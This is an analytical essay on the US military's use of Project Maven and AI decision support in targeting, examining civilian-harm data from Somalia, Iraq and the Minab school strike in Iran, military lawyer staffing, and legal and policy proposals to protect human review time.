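Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's algorithms arrived there. The Intercept published the analysis in November with Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi used the Airwars records to count strikes and minimum civilian deaths in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project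 Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats the figures. The last row of the table below gives deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

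Deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike, the part of the increase that could be relevant to review.

The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from about nine out of 64 to just over 30 out of 153, is also small for records of this size. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in four, so the figures can't rule out a modest improvement.

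The counts depend on how Airwars grades local reports. Airwars' summary page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, using only incidents that US forces have confirmed or that Airwars considers fairly well reported. Shabibi's minimum for just four of those years is higher, at 104, so Shabibi's analysis must use broader criteria or newer records. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths.

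A larger problem is that the US government loosened its rules in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2019) reported that this lifted restrictions from the Obama years. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. According to The Nation, they could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before the person also had to threaten the United States. Other agencies had to vet fewer of the strikes. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve them.

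The government ordered less vetting and lower-level approval, which reduce scrutiny per target whatever the software does. Either change could have raised the harm rate without Maven, or hidden a benefit from it. Because the changes took effect in March, nine of the 24 months in the "before" period fall under the looser rules. A better study would compare those nine months with the two years that followed, so that the main rule change applied to both periods, though nine months may contain too few strikes to support a conclusion.

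The Maven of 2017 was also much narrower than the system US forces used in Iran. Any time it saved was for the people watching drone video, not the lawyers. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. They may have been more accurate in Somalia, since the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. In Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the analysis, Maven's integration lead calls Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. That description gives little reason to think anyone there was using the tool to lengthen reviews.

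Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This counts against confident claims of the opposite, such as Palantir's reply that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The figures also do not show that Maven raised the risk of any given strike. Shabibi acknowledges other causes and notes that the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified.

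The same analysis includes a strike that shows how AI detection can add targets without adding review. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven added a target during a raid already under way, when the commander had little time to find out who was in the vehicle.

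Repeating the Somalia study with today's software would be harder. US Africa Command has reported at least 104 strikes in the country this year, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). But the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so researchers would have to rely on local reports alone.

### A student's death and the missing records

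On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify the targets. She said the benefit of algorithms was speed and that the command had recently had "more opportunities to target".

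One of those strikes hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. Airwars and The Independent traced his family and obtained a letter of condolence dated January 2025 (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). In a report later in 2025, the Pentagon accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. If AI helped to select the car, this was the first time any military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

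The student's death is weak evidence of poor review. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that he had just stepped out of his house after hearing noise overhead. Collateral damage estimates leave out such passers-by, and CENTCOM says it found no errors in the vetting or the estimate. An analyst could have studied the car for a week without knowing that he would walk up to it. But CENTCOM has not published the estimate, so outsiders cannot check whether it accounted for people in the houses along the street.

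A spokesperson for the command first told the investigators that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. Jessica Dorsey, the Utrecht law professor who has written on proportionality and AI, told The Independent that this implied the military kept no record of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike.

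Another possibility is that the records exist but the spokesperson could not match Moore's general remark to one car in al-Qaim. Even so, the investigation into the death there evidently did not settle the matter. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, says none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target. Better records seem feasible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies satellite imagery and runs part of Maven, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products.

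Without a record of whether staff used the tool for each strike, a researcher can compare only the periods before and after it arrived, which dilutes any effect. Suppose one strike in five harms civilians without the tool, and the tool halves this risk when staff use it. If they use it for a fifth of strikes, the overall rate falls only from 20 per cent to 18. In a sample of 153 strikes, that is about three fewer harmful ones, far too few to notice. A similar increase in harm would be just as hard to detect.

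Knowing which strikes used AI would help in judging its effect, but it would not be enough. Staff may use the software mainly for moving or poorly understood targets, which are riskier anyway, so AI-assisted strikes could harm more civilians than other strikes even if the software made each one safer. A study of how carefully people reviewed targets would also need the hours they spent on each file. As long as armies publish neither, individual strikes that investigators have examined closely are better evidence.

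### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Munitions experts matched fragments from the site to the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war.

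The school stood on the same block as a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and its building had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that the school was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and brightly coloured walls became visible from above. Reuters reporters found the school in a local business listing and also found its website, which had years of photographs.

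Officials told The New York Times in March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found a targeting mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had passed on a database entry that still labelled the building a military target, and CENTCOM officers used it to create the coordinates. Sources for a Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also blamed an error in the target list.

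Later reports suggest that some US personnel knew of problems with the intelligence before the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a July CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence on Iranian targets. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of September reporting by American journalists, says that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

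The Pentagon has not published its conclusions. Admiral Cooper told Congress on 19 May that he had ordered a fuller investigation under an outside organisation and that it was nearly finished. He accepted that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but called the site an active Revolutionary Guard base and did not accept responsibility. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* recounts a July CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. O'Connor wrote in late November that the findings were still unreleased. Accounts of the findings therefore come from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to another office or to the software.

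### What part AI played

Accounts of AI's role have changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other data tools, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The interviewees thought the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that CENTCOM had built over decades, whereas AI helps mostly with unknown or moving targets.

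By September, officials involved in the unreleased review were blaming the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline goes further than these findings, since the officials named AI as only one of four causes. The Chinese summary adds that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

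It is less clear whether Maven also proposed the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Klare writes of an AI-generated target list. These reports are consistent with Albergotti's account if the software drew its suggestions from the old list. EconoTimes quotes David Petraeus, a retired general, who believes that a person made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that does not establish how long the review lasted.

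The evidence is consistent with old data having put the school on the list and misplaced trust in software having helped keep it there. Failing to catch the old data because of that trust would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment did not measure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had feared such errors from officers who trust software to do the cross-checking. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify a target must extend to the accuracy and reliability of the AI system. Under that standard, anyone who relied on Maven to detect old data would first have had to find out whether it could do so.

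### Which check should have found the school

The DIA, which maintained the database entry, had the earliest opportunity to correct it. Iran's navy had not been among its priorities, according to The New York Times, so analysts had little reason to revisit a naval base in Minab. The note from 2019 did not reach them. More review time would not have helped a reviewer find the note unless they could search the other system. Fusion software is promoted mainly as a way to combine scattered sources, but these sources were not combined.

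A legal adviser who reads that a building belongs to a naval base has no obvious legal question to raise, and would have had to doubt the facts to catch the mistake. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Claude model inside Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. A justification based on the same entry would have repeated the mistake.

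The collateral damage estimate offered a better chance. Missiles also hit at least six other buildings in the compound, and estimating the harm from each of those strikes should have required looking at an image of the block. The 2015 American method also required a warning to the commander if the newest imagery was more than 90 days old. The Pentagon has not said what imagery the analysts used or whether anyone warned the commander.

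The strongest candidate is the final review of the target before the attack. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers normally check such targets in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand, and can request a computer comparison of old and new images if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one. The New York Times reports a similar rule that intelligence officers should use NGA imagery to update old DIA entries. This check required someone to look at a current image and notice a playground, which takes no new technology or expert knowledge of Iran.

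The comparison would also have been practical. At an assumed ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which seven analysts working 12-hour days could complete in the two days before the war. Some sites would need much longer, but even four times as much work would occupy only 28 people. The base had also been a fixed target for years, so analysts could have checked it earlier.

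After launch, little could have saved the school. A Tomahawk carries no crew who might see children in the yard and turn away.

### An old error, or one that closer review would have caught

Earlier misidentifications support the view that the software was not to blame at Minab. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. In 2021 a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. Lawfare cites the Kabul strike in arguing that the problem at Minab lies with the Defense Department and not with the use of AI in targeting. Albergotti suggests that AI could have prevented the disaster, because a closer comparison of images or an internet search would have found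 the school.

The argument about saved time, however, depends more on why nobody found the mistake than on who made it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Just Security stresses that officers reportedly created the coordinates without checking the data against current imagery. If collation software frees hours for verification, a fixed building listed long before the war should be among the first targets to be rechecked. The command had the software, the imagery and, by CNN's account, the warnings, but it did not use whatever time it had saved to check this target sufficiently.

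Albergotti's point about prevention also weakens the case for the tools. CENTCOM could already have used computer vision to compare old and new images, but by his account a person first had to notice an anomaly and request the comparison. A tool used this way cannot make up for reviewers who lack the time to notice anomalies.

One disaster is weak evidence about the average review. A process that judged 999 targets in 1,000 correctly would produce 13 mistakes in a campaign of 13,000 targets, and one of them could be a school. Cooper testified that his staff had examined 39 incidents of reported harm and linked only Minab to a US strike. His own command made that count within a few days, but if it is even roughly right, it does not suggest that reviewers approved every target without scrutiny.

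A slower war might not have spared the school either. With fewer targets on the first day, planners might have left a minor naval base for later and looked at it again. But Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, so the base could have been on a list of 100 targets as well as one of 1,000. The Belgrade planners had far fewer targets and no such software, and they also did not check.

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This use of AI resembles the image-comparison software that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed in 2022. Such software could have flagged the playground, but its value will depend on whether staff still open the image when the software flags nothing.

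## Lawyers, staffing and the rules on using saved time

Officials named staffing cuts among the causes of the strike on the school in Minab. A military that intends to use saved time for closer review needs reviewers and rules that require such review, so its staffing and rules are evidence of its intentions. This evidence is indirect because governments hire and dismiss people for many reasons. No American official appears to have cited time saved by AI to justify a staffing decision made since 2025.

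### Dismissals and reassignments

In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whom he called "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". West (2026) writes in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* that the Navy's top lawyer retired early, but Rutledge (2026) writes in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* that the Navy's top lawyer was also dismissed.

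According to West, these officers advised the heads of their services on subjects such as personnel and legislation, while other judge advocates advise commanders on strikes. The dismissed officers did not review targets, so their removal affects scrutiny mainly if it makes those other lawyers less willing to object. Federal law forbids officers and officials from interfering with a judge advocate's independent advice. Since the dismissals, Congress has also required the Secretary to give it a reason within five days of removing a service's top lawyer. A lawyer worried about promotion may still object less often, but no one has published counts of objections from before and after 2025 that would test this.

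Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed in July 2026 that he would retire almost a year early. He told Rutledge he was leaving for personal reasons after two years of living apart from his wife, so his departure is weak evidence of pressure on lawyers.

Reassignments affect the hours available more directly. In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges for renewable six-month terms. West reports that the Pentagon has also lent dozens to federal prosecutors in Minnesota, Washington and Tennessee. The limit of 600 is sometimes reported as the number reassigned. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) refers to roughly 600 lawyers in both roles, whereas Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* reports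 a limit of 600 and dozens of reassignments.

Even a few dozen lawyers could make a difference to targeting. At the average rate in Iran of 340 targets a day, 29 lawyers working 12-hour days could spend an hour on each target. But it is unclear whether any of the reassigned lawyers would otherwise have worked on targets, since many judge advocates handle courts-martial or help soldiers with private legal matters.

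The experience of one judge advocate in Minnesota shows what can happen when cases arrive faster than a lawyer can read them. According to West, he had never practised in federal court and received nearly 130 cases in a month. If he worked 200 hours that month, he had about an hour and a half for each case. He admitted that one had slipped "through the cracks", and in February 2026 a judge held him in contempt over the government's repeated failure to obey court orders.

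In June 2026 Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited the assignment of military lawyers to civilian jobs (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026) then described a bipartisan plan for Congress's auditors to study how these assignments affect readiness and morale. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a similar inquiry. Such a study could show how many of these lawyers had come from targeting work.

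### The Pentagon's case for operational law

Hegseth says he wants more legal effort on operations. In the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), he ordered a review of the services' legal offices on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran. He wrote that military lawyers were doing work that civilians could do, which left too few for combat operations. He recommended that judge advocates handle the law of armed conflict and intelligence law, and that the general counsels, the departments' civilian lawyers, handle contracts, real estate and civilian personnel.

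Moving judge advocates' contract and personnel work to civilians could lengthen reviews without any AI. If a command had 30 judge advocates who spent 40 per cent of their time on that work, the move would free the equivalent of 12 full-time lawyers for operations. Hegseth also told the services to preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence, and he allowed the top lawyers to be considered for three-star rank, which they had held until 2025. To explain why rank matters, West quotes an official who said that two-star officers cannot even enter some meetings.

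Other statements suggest that he values speed more than lengthy legal review. He wants lawyers to advise commanders "where seconds and minutes count", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In a Pentagon news story carried by Joint Base San Antonio, he said the review would judge changes only by whether they make the forces more lethal. A lawyer who stops an unlawful strike does badly by that standard unless the Pentagon counts the avoided harm as a military gain. West argues that it should, because lawful conduct helps keep allies and public support.

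Hegseth's complaint about civilian work is also hard to reconcile with the assignments to immigration courts, which he authorised himself. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reported that current and former judge advocates feared he would gut legal oversight. Sean Timmons, a lawyer interviewed by Federal News Network, thought a clearer division of work sounded prudent but expected the review to reduce the number of military lawyers, since leaders can leave posts unfilled. Hegseth's order set no target for that number.

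The services had 45 days to report and six months, ending in September, to make any changes. By May at least one service had filed its plan, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), but the department declined to describe the findings. On 8 May Hegseth ordered a standing panel to examine the whole legal system and issue interim reports, but no final report. The Pentagon was still calling a review "forthcoming" on 4 November, judging by a headline listed in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026). The department has not published how many judge advocates now work on operations.

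### Targeting cells and civilian-protection offices

The Pentagon has not published the size of its targeting cells before and after Maven either, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The exercise cell of 20 people suggests that the cells have shrunk, but CNN reported that more data required more reviewers. It is unclear whether the officials who mentioned staffing cuts after Minab meant targeting staff. The Israeli army says its targeting staff has grown.

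The evidence is clearer for the American offices that study civilian harm. Congress required the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths. The Trump administration has tried to close it, but an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that closing it would require a change in the law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (July 2026) describes the resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing strikes afterwards as significantly curtailed, but gives no staff numbers.

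These specialists help commanders understand who lives around a target, and they work out afterwards what went wrong, but they do not approve targets. Without them, a reviewer may have more time to assess the suspected rocket warehouse but less information about the families nearby. The military also loses people who could check whether its reviews catch mistakes.

Deptula, the retired US Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would suit a war with China. The Pentagon, in its action plan on civilian harm, presents its measures as suitable for both kinds of war. Even if Deptula is right, a government that wanted to use saved time to protect civilians would have good reason to keep the staff who already know how to do that.

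### Software for the lawyers

Some software is meant to shorten the lawyers' own work. The Air Force has contracted VISIMO to develop an AI assistant for judge advocates, in partnership with the US Military Academy at West Point and with advice from its Lieber Institute. According to Potomac Officers Club's *VISIMO Lands Air Force Contract to Develop AI Tool for Judge Advocates*, the assistant would use language processing and computer vision to help lawyers analyse targets. VISIMO expects it to speed up legal advice significantly, and its chief data scientist said the largely manual process endangers soldiers.

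The contract is a Phase I award under a small-business programme, which means the company is studying whether the idea is feasible. The announcement shows that the Air Force is interested, but it includes no test results or date for use in operations, so it isn't evidence that the assistant improves review. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, found few concrete signs that states meant to use such software to decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets. The closest thing to a legal tool in use in the field is the Claude model inside Maven, which reportedly drafts a legal justification for each strike.

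VISIMO also suggests that public defenders could use its assistant. It cites a study in which public defenders spent an average of under six minutes reviewing each case where the client pleaded guilty and was sentenced at the first appearance. Faster reading would help public defenders and military lawyers only if their caseloads did not grow to match.

Suppose a lawyer reviews 20 targets in a ten-hour day, spending 20 minutes finding the relevant material for each target and ten minutes judging it. If an AI assistant cuts the search to five minutes, the lawyer can spend 25 minutes judging each target. At 40 targets a day, the time for judgment falls back to ten minutes per target, and at 60 it falls to five.

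A search tool also seems safer than one that drafts the legal conclusion, because a lawyer who starts with a finished justification has less reason to look for what it omits.

### When saved time makes a check compulsory

Freeing up time can change which checks are feasible, and so which ones Article 57 requires, although the article does not mention saved time. Under Wolf's test, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its burden on the military, which includes delay, extra resources, danger to troops and missed targets. If software frees an hour of an analyst's time, an hour-long check is less of a burden than before, and a check that was once too burdensome may become compulsory.

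The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) comes closer to stating such a duty. In it, Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, discusses US Army counterfire (fire against enemy artillery). She writes that when planners have more time and information, closer validation of targets becomes feasible "and the law correspondingly expects more". Her claim goes further than Schmitt's remark that failing to use the tools might be unlawful, because it also concerns how planners use the extra time.

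Ezekannagha draws on the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which requires commanders to assess the available information in good faith. Software that sorts intelligence quickly makes more of it available, so she thinks commanders must learn how the software works. The manual's examples of precautions include rechecking previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. The naval base in Minab was an obvious candidate for this.

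The extra time may be more useful to someone other than the officer who approves a name. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a mistake can occur, from choosing the features that mark someone as a militant to locating that person later. Analysts could use the time to measure how often the software is wrong, which Wolf would use to decide which further checks are worthwhile. In his example, a measure that halves the mistakes helps far more when 20% of suggestions are wrong than when 1% are. For every 1,000 suggestions, it would prevent 100 mistakes in the first case and five in the second.

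The legal case for using saved time to check a tool's suggestions therefore weakens as the tool becomes more accurate, which is awkward for anyone who wants the law to guarantee longer reviews.

### Whether lost strikes count as a cost

Armies that prefer more strikes can also rely on the word "feasible". It usually means what is practicable given humanitarian considerations and military ones, including tempo. Wolf accepts that the same staff will process fewer targets if operators take longer over each one. Ezekannagha notes that the law sets no minimum standard of precaution beyond feasibility. The law permits fewer checks when troops are returning fire at guns that will soon move. She also thinks better information may allow commanders to delegate more decisions, which would take senior officers out of some reviews.

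The effect of a further check on the number of strikes therefore depends on how the commander has already used the saved time. At 20 targets a day, the invented team with its tool has 70 hours left after reviewing each target for an hour, so another half-hour check on each would use ten of those hours without reducing the number of strikes. At 67 targets a day, the team has no spare hours, and the same check would reduce the number of targets to 50.

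Suppose that one in ten of the targets that pass the first review is a mistake, and that the further check would catch half of these. With the check, the team at full capacity would make two or three mistaken strikes a day instead of six or seven, but only 45 correct ones instead of 60. A commander could call the 15 lost strikes a military disadvantage and argue that the check is not feasible. That argument is fairly strong if the 15 targets are rocket launchers about to fire, but weak if they are warehouses that will still be there next week, because the check would only postpone those strikes.

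Human Rights Watch rejects part of the commander's argument. In its June 2026 briefing, it says that an army cannot excuse missing precautions by citing a lack of time for verification if its own choice of an AI-enabled method shortened that time. This is persuasive when the attacker sets the deadline, but less so when the enemy's movement sets it. The same reasoning should apply to an army that adds targets without adding reviewers, since that also leaves less time to verify each target.

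The legal case for a duty to spend saved time on verification is therefore strongest when the attack can be delayed and the tool often makes mistakes. The duty would still allow an army to attack a larger number of lawful targets, as long as it made every feasible check on each one.

It is also unclear who would be in breach. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, but ministers and personnel offices usually decide how many lawyers a command has. A commander without enough lawyers may be right that another check was not practicable at the time. Wolf quotes the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as saying that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. On that reading, part of the duty arises before any particular attack, but it still falls on the commander and not on the minister who decided the staffing.

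### Proposals to reserve time for review

Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI "within the cognitive capacities of users". It also wants them to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until this and other safeguards exist. It does not say how many targets a person can judge. An army could find out by planting mistakes in the list of proposed targets and measuring the workload at which reviewers begin to miss them.

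If the limit turned out to be 36 targets per reviewer in a 12-hour day, or 20 minutes per target, 28 reviewers could handle 1,000 targets a day. The military burden would be modest for an army willing to supply that many reviewers, but an army that was not would have to delay every target above the limit. A moratorium would be a much greater burden, because forces would lose the tools for this purpose. A ceiling on targets per reviewer would also protect review time more directly than Shany and Shereshevsky's thresholds for civilian harm.

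American legislators have proposed narrower rules. One Senate bill in Just Security's survey, by Kirsten Gillibrand, would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous AI outputs. Most targets would go ahead without delay, so the rule would do little to hinder military operations, but a wrong output marked as high-confidence would get no extra review. Another bill, by Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon study when AI improves or degrades its staff's performance, which could help set a workload limit. According to Just Security, the bills do not specify how much time an operator needs.

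The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". The bill's effect on review would depend on whether the revised directive protected reviewers' time or only required a human decision.

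Disclosure would be a less demanding option. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes that Congress question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Questioning officials would not give reviewers more time, but it could help if officials had to reveal how many people review targets, how long they spend and how often they reject one, because cuts to review would then be visible. The defence department would have to keep records, and it could give sensitive figures in closed session.

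Some critics would rather slow decisions down. Wolf cites the International Committee of the Red Cross among those who stress the duty to verify when armies use these tools, and Woodcock and Dorsey defend friction for similar reasons. But a compulsory delay does not by itself give reviewers more hours. If the hypothetical team had to hold every target for six hours and still clear 67 a day, each target would get the same hour of review as before. The delay would allow time for newer images to arrive and other agencies to reply, which is useful for a fixed site. Moving targets might escape, so an army would want an exception for them, and commanders under pressure could apply it too broadly.

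Ezekannagha's recommendations are easier to adopt because commanders could order them without new legislation. Units would check their databases on a schedule, name someone responsible at each level, and decide who may change the settings for collateral damage estimates. These tasks would use some of the saved hours.

No state appears to have adopted a minimum review time or a ceiling on targets per reviewer.

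| Proposal | What it would secure | Military cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits based on cognitive capacity (Human Rights Watch) | Time for each target, if states set a number | More reviewers, or targets that wait | Recommendation to states |
| Extra review of uncertain outputs (Gillibrand) | A second look at doubtful suggestions | Delay for those targets | Senate bill, 2026 |
| Questions to officials (Hathaway and colleagues) | Possible disclosure of review practice | Record-keeping and some loss of secrecy | Proposal to Congress |
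| Compulsory delay | Time for new intelligence, but no extra staff hours | Some moving targets escape | No known adoption |
| Scheduled checks of databases (Ezekannagha) | Staff time for finding old or wrong data | Some of the saved hours | Recommendation to commanders |
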